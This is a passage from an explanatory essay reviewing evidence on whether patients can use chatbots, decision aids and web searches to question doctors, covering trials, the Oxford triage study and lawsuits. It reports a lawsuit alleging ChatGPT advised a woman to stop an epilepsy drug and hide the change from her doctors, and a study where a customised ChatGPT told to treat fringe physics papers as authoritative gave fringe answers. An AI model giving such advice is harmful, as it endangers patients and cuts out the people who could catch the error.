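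Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a patient can see whether a treatment worked, at least when the illness would not have gone away by itself.

Most people's experience with a chatbot, however, is a poor guide to its accuracy on medical questions. Riley also asked Perplexity about his mortgage and when the Seattle Mariners were playing. Anyone can verify the time of a baseball game, but a correct answer about that is no evidence that the chatbot is right about leukemia. Personal experience is also a small sample. A chatbot that is right only 70% of the time will get five questions in a row right about one time in six. Trials measure accuracy much better, but only for one model on one task, and companies replace their models often. Patients rarely know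 their own doctor's track record either, although Goldman thinks they can infer something from who trained the doctor.

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, but Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but doubts that they can reliably settle it by working out which expert to trust. If he is right, a patient who has weighed up her doctor against a chatbot should not be very confident in her conclusion.

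### Knowing what to ignore

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that chatbots lack a kind of knowledge that scientists get from each other rather than from reading. Scientists learn what not to read through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues, and can dismiss fringe work without much agonizing. A chatbot has only the text, and its answers usually follow mainstream science because the mainstream dominates technical writing on the internet.

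To show how fragile this is, the researchers took twenty fringe physics papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative views. Ten were about gravitational waves and ten were about the fine-structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics. The researchers uploaded each set to a custom version of ChatGPT and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Experts then marked the answers out of ten. The custom versions mostly scored between 0 and 2, while ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, mostly scored 7 or more. The fringe answers were fluent and detailed, and the researchers saw no reason to think non-specialists would find them unconvincing.

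This evidence mainly concerns deliberate manipulation. Ordinary ChatGPT's good marks suggest that most users will get the mainstream view. But a patient who pastes in a fringe paper and asks what it means for her treatment may be doing something similar on a small scale.

In another test, closer to everyday use, Collins and colleagues asked several chatbots to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. It involved a neutron star with ten times the mass of the sun, about four times the physical limit, and a black hole too heavy for LIGO to detect. Only one or two of the chatbots flagged the impossible neutron star, and none flagged the undetectable black hole. The researchers acknowledge that writing such a prompt took considerable expertise, and newer models may do better. But patients can easily build a false premise into a question without any expertise.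 Someone who asks how Richter's transformation affects his treatment, without asking whether he has it, may get a sensible answer about a condition he doesn't have.

### Whether readers can tell good answers from bad

A bad answer does less damage if readers recognize it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in NEJM AI, tested whether readers do in three online experiments with about 100 people each. The researchers took 150 medical questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians' ratings placed 56% of the AI's answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. Each participant saw ten questions, each with one answer from either a doctor or the AI.

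The first experiment's analysis included 98 people, who guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. They were fairly confident, averaging about 3.9 on a five-point scale whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people gave their opinions of the answers without being told who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers and said they were about as likely to follow either.

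These readers had some ability to tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, since they rejected 13% of the inaccurate answers and only 5% of the accurate ones. But if accurate and inaccurate answers were equally common, an answer they called valid would have only about a 52% chance of being accurate, compared with 50% for one picked at random.

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of the real source. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Physicians who did not know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors', but those who knew it rated the AI's answers lower. A doctor who dismisses a chatbot's answer may therefore be reacting partly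 to its source.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models give far fewer inaccurate answers, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to today's chatbots. The researchers expect their findings about readers to hold for newer models, which is plausible, since better writing should not make the remaining errors easier to spot. The experiments are also limited as evidence about real patients, because the participants were mostly aged 18 to 49, judged answers to other people's medical questions, and could not ask the AI anything further. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, adds that doctors tend to answer forum questions as volunteers and may not have given their best answers. That weakens the comparison with doctors, but it does not explain why readers approved of so many inaccurate AI answers.

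### Lawsuits, and what single cases can show

Two lawsuits from 2026 allege that ChatGPT's advice caused serious physical harm. In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blocked lung artery. KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026) identifies the model as ChatGPT 4o. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that, according to the suit, the medical advice was often mixed with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

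The other suit is over the February 2026 death of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she cut her daily dose of the drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce the drug without medical supervision and advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. As of late October, no court had tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death. If ChatGPT did advise her to hide the change, that advice also removed the best chance for someone to catch the mistake.

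A legal complaint gives only one side's account. Even when the facts are clear, a single case cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot, which is why Ben Riley does not go as far as blaming AI for his father's death. A handful of cases also cannot show how common such harm is, because courts and reporters mostly hear about the gravest ones. Rescue stories likewise cannot show how often chatbots help.

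A well-documented case can show that a particular safeguard is not enough. Chatbot users are often told to check the sources and talk to their doctor, and Joe Riley did both. He also had scientific training, a son who wrote a newsletter about the limits of AI, and an oncologist who warned him that he might lose his chance of treatment if he kept waiting.

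## The view that asking works better than overruling, and the trials behind it

Joe Riley had already made up his mind when he talked to his oncologist. Supporters of a third view think many lay challenges go wrong in this way. They want people to use AI to work out what to ask, then hear the professional's answer before deciding. If they are right, the same chatbot can make a decision better or worse, depending on whether the patient asks the doctor about its answer or treats that answer as settled.

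Douglas Spotts, a Pennsylvania doctor on the board of the American Academy of Family Physicians, stated this view in November 2026 in TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* He thinks AI is helpful for "preparation, education and follow-up questions" but does not replace a doctor's personal advice. He asks patients what they have seen online and heard from AI so he can help them sort through it.

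The argument is that patients and doctors know different things, and a question lets them combine what they know while the decision is still open. A mistaken question also does little harm, because the doctor can explain why the treatment is right and the patient can continue it. In the invented example of 1,000 judgments, taking challenges back to the professional led to more correct decisions than always overruling them.

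But that result depended on the professional accepting most good objections and few bad ones. Patients also have to ask before they act. TechTarget cites an August 2026 survey of 1,250 insured adults in which 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor. A request phrased as a question can still leave hardly any room for an answer, as the script ChatGPT wrote for Cheryl Reed was meant to do.

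### How shared decision-making works

Shared decision-making gives patients' questions a regular place in the consultation. Glyn Elwyn and colleagues divided it into three steps in *Shared Decision Making* (2012). In "choice talk", the clinician tells the patient there is a choice to make. In "option talk", the clinician describes the options, often using prepared material. In "decision talk", the clinician helps the patient work out what matters most to him and decide. According to *From consultation to choice*, the team revised the model in 2017 and replaced the first step with "team talk", in which the clinician invites the patient into a partnership.

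For example, the doctor might first tell Marcus and Tomás, the two men with slow-growing prostate tumors, that treatment and monitoring are both reasonable. She would then compare the chances of death and of spread under each option, and ask each man how he felt about living with an untreated cancer and about the side effects of treatment. The two men could hear the same facts and sensibly choose differently.

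Doctors do this much less than the model recommends. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?* reviewed studies that used OPTION, a 0-to-100 scale of how much a doctor involves the patient. Across 21 studies of doctors without special training, the median score was 16. Doctors most often cite time pressure, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Shared Decision Making*, and some say the approach doesn't suit certain patients or clinical situations. If doctors rarely start the process, patients may have to, and researchers have spent decades testing ways to help them.

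### What decision aids achieve

A decision aid is prepared material about a specific medical choice. At a minimum, it explains what the decision is, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter to them.

Stacey and colleagues combined 209 randomized trials of such aids in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The trials had 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions, many about heart treatments, cancer screening or cancer treatment. The comparison groups received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. The table gives the main results, including decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain people feel about a choice.

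| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Trials | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | High |
| Decisional conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | High |
| Decisional conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
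| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | High |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

Consultations took no more time when patients used an aid beforehand, and only 1.5 minutes more when they used it with the clinician.

These results are a partial answer to critics who fear that information mostly makes people surer of themselves. On average, people who used decision aids felt better informed, but they also knew more and had a more accurate idea of the risks.

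But these are the risks of the options, such as the chance that a cancer will spread. Knowing them does not tell a patient how likely her doctor is to have made a mistake. Even a choice that matches her values perfectly can rest on a wrong diagnosis, if the decision aid was about a disease she didn't have.

### Getting patients to ask

Question prompt lists, which suggest questions to patients before a consultation, are closer to what the third view recommends. Kinnersley and colleagues' 2007 Cochrane review, *Interventions before healthcare consultations for helping patients get the information they require*, covered these lists, coaching and similar help in 33 trials with 8,244 patients. On average, the help increased question asking by 0.27 standard deviations, so a typical patient who received it asked more questions than about 61% of those who did not. Satisfaction rose by only 0.09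 standard deviations. Patients' knowledge appeared to fall slightly, although that could easily have been chance.

The reviewers concluded that the benefits were limited and suggested that future studies look at whether patients ask better questions. The quality of questions matters more than their number for catching errors, since one question about a lymph node missing from the summary is more useful than ten routine ones about parking and follow-up appointments.

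A newer review of cancer care, Han, Liu and colleagues' *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (2025), is no more encouraging. It analyzed 14 trials with 2,678 patients. Patients with lists asked somewhat more questions, but leaving out any one of six trials changed that result. Lists made no significant difference to patients' satisfaction or to how they rated communication with their doctors. About a week later, patients with lists were slightly more anxious, perhaps because some of the questions were about prognosis and the end of life. Shared decision-making improved in two trials that measured it.

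The increase in questions was clearer when the lists came with an explanation for the patient, encouragement from the doctor, or both. In a French trial, for example, patients took home a booklet of 112 questions, and their doctors followed a script that invited patients to ask some of them. A chatbot can explain a list of questions to a patient, but it can't make the doctor welcome them.

Shepherd and colleagues tried a much shorter list, in *Three questions that patients can ask to improve the quality of information* (2011):

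- What are my options?
- What are the benefits and harms?
- How likely are these?

For *Three Simple Questions to Implement Evidence-Based Practice and Increase Patient Involvement* (2010), Barratt, Shepherd and colleagues sent two actors, each posing as a patient with depression, to 18 family doctors in Sydney. Each doctor saw both actors, but only one of the actors asked the three questions. The doctors had agreed to such visits but didn't know when they would happen or what the study was about. The researchers secretly recorded the consultations, and two coders who didn't know the study's purpose scored the transcripts.

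The doctors gave more information to the actor who asked the questions. In her visits they scored 21.4 out of 40 for communicating evidence and patient preferences, compared with 16.6 in the other visits. Their OPTION score for involving the patient was 36 out of 100 when she asked the questions and 25 in the other visits. That is a large effect for three short questions. But the same actor asked them every time, so some of the difference may have been due to her manner. Since neither actor was ill, the study could not measure effects on health.

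Many real patients will ask the questions if shown how. Shepherd, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making?*, analyzed 121 people who had watched a four-minute video in the waiting room of a family planning clinic. Of these, 69% said they had asked at least one of the questions, and 29% said they had asked all three. Among those with a decision to make, the figures were 87% and 43%. Patients were least likely to ask how likely the benefits and harms were, which they need to know to weigh them. The study had no comparison group, and some patients said in interviews that they would have asked similar questions anyway. A British campaign built around the same questions was popular with patients and clinicians, but Shepherd and colleagues say its effectiveness remains uncertain.

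The three questions also presuppose that the diagnosis is correct. Suppose a woman feels low because of an underactive thyroid, but her doctor diagnoses depression. The doctor could answer all three questions accurately, but the answers would be about treatments for the wrong condition. She would do better to ask what else could explain her symptoms, a question Adam Rodman suggests patients ask a chatbot.

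### Google's trial of AI visit preparation

Unlike a printed list, a chatbot can ask about a patient's situation before suggesting questions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They recruited American adults through the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions.

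The researchers instructed the control chatbot to respond as it normally would, stick to health topics, avoid giving medical advice, and keep a summary that could include questions for the doctor. The other two chatbots followed a ten-step plan, and one gave shorter replies. Both asked about the visit and the patient's concerns, explained what was likely to happen, and suggested the most important questions to ask. They also encouraged patients to ask about alternatives, such as trying a lifestyle change before a drug, and to think about what they would do if a treatment failed. The researchers also told them not to diagnose or recommend treatments. The two gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

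Right after 460 of the conversations, patients rated how prepared they felt. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know the study's design, separately reviewed 272 completed conversations. The table shows how often each group gave 4 or 5 out of 5. The clinicians' overall ratings count a conversation only if every relevant part scored 4 or 5.

| Rating | Ten-step plan | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
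| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patient was satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinician rated the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinician rated it well suited to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Clinician rated the suggested questions and topics comprehensive | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| Clinician rated it medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

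The small difference in safety and the difference for the questions and topics could both be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. Since the model was the same throughout, they support the third view's central claim that how people use AI matters, not just how capable it is.

The results for the suggested questions are more mixed. Patients who used the ten-step plan were more confident that they knew what to ask. Clinicians did not rate their questions and topics as more complete, but did rate them as suited to the patient more often (98.9% of conversations versus 92.3%), so the added confidence had some basis. It is impossible to tell from these ratings whether patients' confidence rose by the right amount.

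Tan and colleagues also checked whether patients felt best prepared after the conversations that clinicians rated highest, and found no significant correlation between any of the patients' ratings and any of the clinicians'. A weak correlation may still exist, because the researchers were testing for correlations stronger than 0.3 and the clinicians' ratings were mostly high, with little variation. Even so, how well prepared a patient feels is a poor guide to how good the preparation was.

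The trial lost most of its participants. The researchers randomized 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started using a chatbot. After removing empty conversations, those unrelated to health and some others, the researchers analyzed 866 conversations with 802 people, or 13% of those randomized. Half of the people who started with the ten-step plan remained in the analysis, compared with 42% of those who started with the control chatbot. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but uneven losses can undo that. Participants finished only 58% of the analyzed conversations. The clinicians reviewed only finished conversations, and the unfinished ones may well have been worse.

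Very little is known about the visits. Two weeks later, the researchers received 95 follow-up responses, 59 of them from people who had seen a clinician in the meantime. Of these, 33 of the 46 who had used the ten-step plan said they had raised the topics they prepared, as did 9 of the 13 who had used the control chatbot. Those proportions are nearly the same, and the groups are too small to show much. The researchers did not ask the doctors whether the questions had helped.

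All the researchers worked for Google, and its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. The clinicians' blinded reviews offer some protection against bias, but Google designed both the product and the chatbot it was compared with. More importantly, everyone in the trial used AI, so the results can't show whether more or fewer than 57% of patients would have felt prepared if they had used a printed list or spent ten minutes writing their own notes.

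### Whether preparation changes the doctor's decision

A trial in western China did include patients who prepared without AI, and it followed them into the consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,069 patients and relatives at two busy hospitals. Two thirds of them first spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and medical history, then produced a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The rest went straight to the specialist.

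Consultations took 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. The patients who had used it also rated communication with the doctor as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 on average compared with 3.44. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have affected their ratings.

However, the researchers detected no difference in the doctors' decisions, as the specialists' notes on diagnoses, tests and treatment plans were similar in both groups. Tao and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that the doctors did not just copy the AI's suggestions. But it also means that the trial gives no evidence that PreA corrected the doctors' mistakes. There may have been few to correct, since PreA's reports contradicted the doctors' notes in less than 6% of cases, although many notes were too incomplete to compare. A comparison of whole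 groups could also have missed a few important corrections. The trial tests the third view only indirectly, because PreA informed the doctor and did not coach the patient to ask anything.

Another Chinese trial suggests that people can learn to use a chatbot better. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 2,113 people consult a health chatbot, about half of them after short video lessons on how to start, steer and end the conversation. Evaluators read the conversations and scored how well people understood their own health needs. Those who took the lessons averaged 2.95 and the others 2.34, and people aged 40 or over gained about twice as much as younger people. Again, everyone used AI, and the researchers measured awareness rather than whether anyone made a better decision.

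### Whether asking corrects errors

None of these results show how often patients' questions corrected a wrong professional judgment, which is the main objection to using them as evidence for the third view. The trials show that patients can learn more, ask more and feel better prepared. It is plausible that this leads to fewer errors, but the trials have hardly tested it.

One reason is that decision aids are mostly for a different kind of decision. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, they are particularly useful for choices that depend on preferences, "when there is no 'correct' medical option". Marcus and Tomás faced such a choice, and neither man chose wrongly. Joe Riley and his oncologist disagreed about whether his cancer had turned aggressive, and his preferences had no bearing on that. A method that helps people choose between two reasonable treatments may not help someone who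 is wrong about which disease he has.

Chatbots also lack the safeguards that decision aids have. The people who write a decision aid can check the evidence and balance the options before any patient sees it. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, usually with nobody reviewing it first, and the answer depends on how the patient phrases the question and what she leaves out. Even with Google's ten-step plan and instructions that kept the chatbot away from diagnosis and treatment advice, 6% of the completed conversations fell short of a clearly positive safety rating on at least one step. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for reasons to stop a drug may get only one side of the case. She can get a more balanced answer by asking for the benefits and harms of every option, including staying on the drug, but she has to think to ask.

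Research on AI is also limited. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a 2026 review, found only five studies that used language models like those behind chatbots to support shared decision-making.

Another problem with asking is that the person who answers may be the one who made the mistake. "Are you sure?" invites a doctor to repeat a conclusion. A question about a fact that both people can check, such as the measurement in an ultrasound report, is harder to dismiss. A chatbot could help patients find such facts, but none of these trials tested it for that purpose.

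Measuring corrected errors would be difficult in ordinary practice, because most professional judgments are right. Suppose doctors' final decisions are wrong 10% of the time, and better questions would reduce that to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and someone would have to establish the correct answer for every patient.

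Actors would make this much easier, as they did for the three questions. Researchers could write a case that doctors often get wrong, and would know the right diagnosis from the start. If 40% of doctors normally missed it and a chatbot's questions cut that to 25%, about 150 visits with the questions and 150 without would probably be enough to detect the difference. The actors would also have to present cases that doctors usually get right, so that researchers could measure how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis because of the same questions.

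## Whether search engines and chatbots make lay judgments more accurate

Search engines and chatbots can help a patient catch a doctor's mistake only if they help her judge her own case more accurately. Researchers can test this without involving her doctor. They give laypeople a written medical case with a known answer and compare how well people do with and without the tool. Most of these tests score diagnosis and triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care and where to seek it).

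### What a web search adds

The largest test of internet searching took place in April 2019, before ChatGPT. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) asked 5,000 American adults to each read one of 48 short medical cases and imagine it was happening to a close family member. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses and chose one of four levels of urgency, from letting the problem get better on its own to calling 911. They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

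Searching helped a little with diagnosis and not at all with triage. The share of people whose three diagnoses included the right one rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. About 74% correctly judged whether the case needed care within a day, both before and after the search.

That small gain is the difference between two larger numbers. After searching, 478 people (9.6%) went from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, while 268 (5.4%) went from right to wrong. The other 85% stayed right or stayed wrong. The study had no comparison group that thought about the case for another 12 minutes without searching, so the search may not have caused all of these changes.

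Levine and Mehrotra also gave the cases to 21 primary care doctors, who could not use the internet. The doctors got the diagnosis right 95.7% of the time, more than 40 percentage points more often than laypeople did even after searching. Doctors would presumably do worse in practice, because the cases were clearly written and left out obscure conditions. Among the laypeople, those who described their health as poor were right about 16 percentage points more often than otherwise similar people in excellent health. Experience of illness may make some patients better judges than the average figures suggest.

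A smaller Dutch study, *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information* (Kwakernaak, Eekhof and colleagues, 2019), found a much larger gain. In it, 155 adults each tried to identify one of four minor ailments. Before searching, 11% were right, compared with 44% afterwards. Fifty-five people went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

The cases and the scoring explain part of the difference. The four ailments were carpal tunnel syndrome (a squeezed nerve in the wrist), a common kind of vertigo, and two harmless skin conditions, which participants saw in pictures. One of the skin conditions was xanthelasma, yellowish deposits around the eyes. Few laypeople know the word, but 66% of those shown that picture had identified the condition by the end. Participants also had to settle on a single diagnosis, and anyone who thought they recognized the condition skipped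 the search. Both rules kept the starting score low, which left more room for improvement.

But among people who started out wrong, 40% found the right answer in the Dutch study, compared with 19% in the American one. The Dutch participants came from a consumer association's panel and already used the internet for medical information, and most had a higher education. They were probably better at searching than the average American adult.

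How people searched may also have mattered. Half of the Dutch participants who typed in symptoms reached the right diagnosis, compared with 31% of those who searched for a disease they already had in mind. Some of that gap comes from one hard case, a picture of a harmless growth called seborrheic keratosis. Most people who saw it feared something severe and searched for a particular disease, and only 20% got it right. Still, a patient who suspects her doctor has missed a particular disease will naturally search for that disease.

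### The Oxford trial

A chatbot could improve on a search engine by applying general information to the details of a case. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from the trial mentioned earlier, in which chatbots did far better alone than people did with their help. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the trial from Oxford between August and October 2024 and reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

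Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots.

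| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | n/a |
| Chatbot mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | n/a |
| Participant named a relevant condition | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | 47% |
| Chatbot chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | n/a |
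| Participant chose the right course of action | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group was significantly better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. It did so 47% of the time, according to Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. There was no significant difference in how often people chose the right course of action, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

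Bean and colleagues' conclusion on their project page that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment" holds for naming conditions but not for triage, where the choice of tool made no detectable difference. Even when given the full scenarios, the chatbots were much weaker at triage than at naming conditions. They chose the right action only 56% of the time on average, so perfect communication with users would still have left people wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

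### Where the right answers got lost

Chatbots often failed to mention a relevant condition because people left out information. When given the full scenario, chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they named one in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of the 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

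The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) gives the example of a participant who told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had left out details of how bad the pain was, where it was and how often it came, which would probably have pointed to gallstones.

Doctors learn to ask for such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical AI skip this step by giving the model a case that someone has already organized. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A tool that leaves patients to decide what is relevant loses much of the benefit of a doctor's questions.

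Newer chatbots also struggle when they have little information. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a test in which versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok tended to reach conclusions too soon from limited early information, but did well once they had more details of the case.

Small differences in wording could matter as much as missing facts. Two participants in the Oxford trial had the scenario with the sudden headache caused by bleeding around the brain, and they sent chatbots very similar descriptions.

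One person was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Andrew Bean told Riddle that the second person had described "the worst headache I've ever had". A doctor would have asked the first person how bad the headache was.

People left out even more right answers after the chatbot had mentioned them. Chatbots brought up a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half that share of people's final answers named one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% were relevant. People named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% were relevant, so they chose barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

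Some people made the task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. Others handled the chatbot well. One seems to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, and a few steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an AI model in place of each participant. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate how much it helps real people.

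The trial has two important limits. First, participants described someone else's symptoms from a written scenario, whereas real patients can feel where it hurts and have more reason to be thorough. Second, all three models date from 2024. Current models have far more medical knowledge, but the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario, so newer models will help mainly if they are better at drawing out the facts and making the right answer stand out.

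### Good advice that people don't take

People often keep a wrong answer even after a tool has given them the right one. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a randomized trial in which people first decided how urgent a case was, then used either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%).

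Ada users who started out wrong and received correct advice switched to the right answer 37% of the time (63 of 170 cases). Those who started out right and received incorrect advice kept the right answer 72% of the time (21 of 29). By keeping their first answers, users avoided most of Ada's mistakes but also missed most of the benefit of its correct advice.

Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that people could safely manage at home. Users recognized 13.1% of these before using Ada and 36.9% afterwards. With ChatGPT, the share fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. If patients react the same way in real life, ChatGPT will lead more of them to see a doctor unnecessarily.

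Few trials have measured whether newer chatbots improve people's judgment. The Google and Chinese trials of visit preparation used more recent models, but measured how prepared people felt and how their consultations went, not whether they could identify a condition. A more relevant trial finished in July 2025. According to the trial listing on Syfrah (2025), researchers in Wuhan planned to enroll 6,360 people, each of whom would judge one of 48 cases before and after using either a search engine or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

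The Wuhan team does not appear to have published its results. The researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes and search engine users who finished in under three. The chatbot group may therefore include a larger share of careful participants, which could affect the comparison.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

If people don't know what to tell a chatbot, it could ask them questions. Until recently, researchers had little evidence on how this works with real symptoms. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of 19 studies of self-triage, included four on chatbots, and none of the four let patients enter their own symptoms.

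Google researchers have since done this on a large scale. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited people through the app for Fitbit, Google's fitness tracker. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 of them described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini, assigned at random.

The baseline version was meant to resemble an ordinary chatbot. It was instructed to stick to health topics and list possible diagnoses, so users mostly steered the conversation. Two other versions worked through the questions that doctors ask when they take a history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them better or worse. One asked a fixed set of questions, while the other could adapt or skip them. The last two versions chose their own questions. One updated its list of diagnoses after every reply, and the other waited until the end.

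Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots against the diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a health professional. Clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases and checked whether the professional's diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the baseline, by about 28% on average. The two that used doctors' standard questions included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own did so 72.1% of the time, but this difference could be due to chance.

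By asking questions, a chatbot can get some of the information that people would otherwise leave out, but according to Breda and colleagues, the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. People may welcome more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations (2025)*, 130 people compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asked for more context, and found the second more helpful.

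But SymptomAI scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. If better questions raised the chatbots' rate from 69% to 95% and people still named a relevant condition half as often, they would do so in about 48% of cases, which is about the same as the control group without a chatbot.

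The study is also less useful for understanding professional errors because the researchers treated the professional's diagnosis as correct. If a chatbot disagreed with a doctor who was wrong, they counted the disagreement as the chatbot's mistake. A lesser problem is that fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

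In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which is meant, among other things, to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it at Mount Sinai in New York. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, to produce 960 responses.

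In the result that made headlines, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone straight to an emergency department. It also made the opposite mistake, recommending a doctor's visit in 65% of cases that people could have monitored at home.

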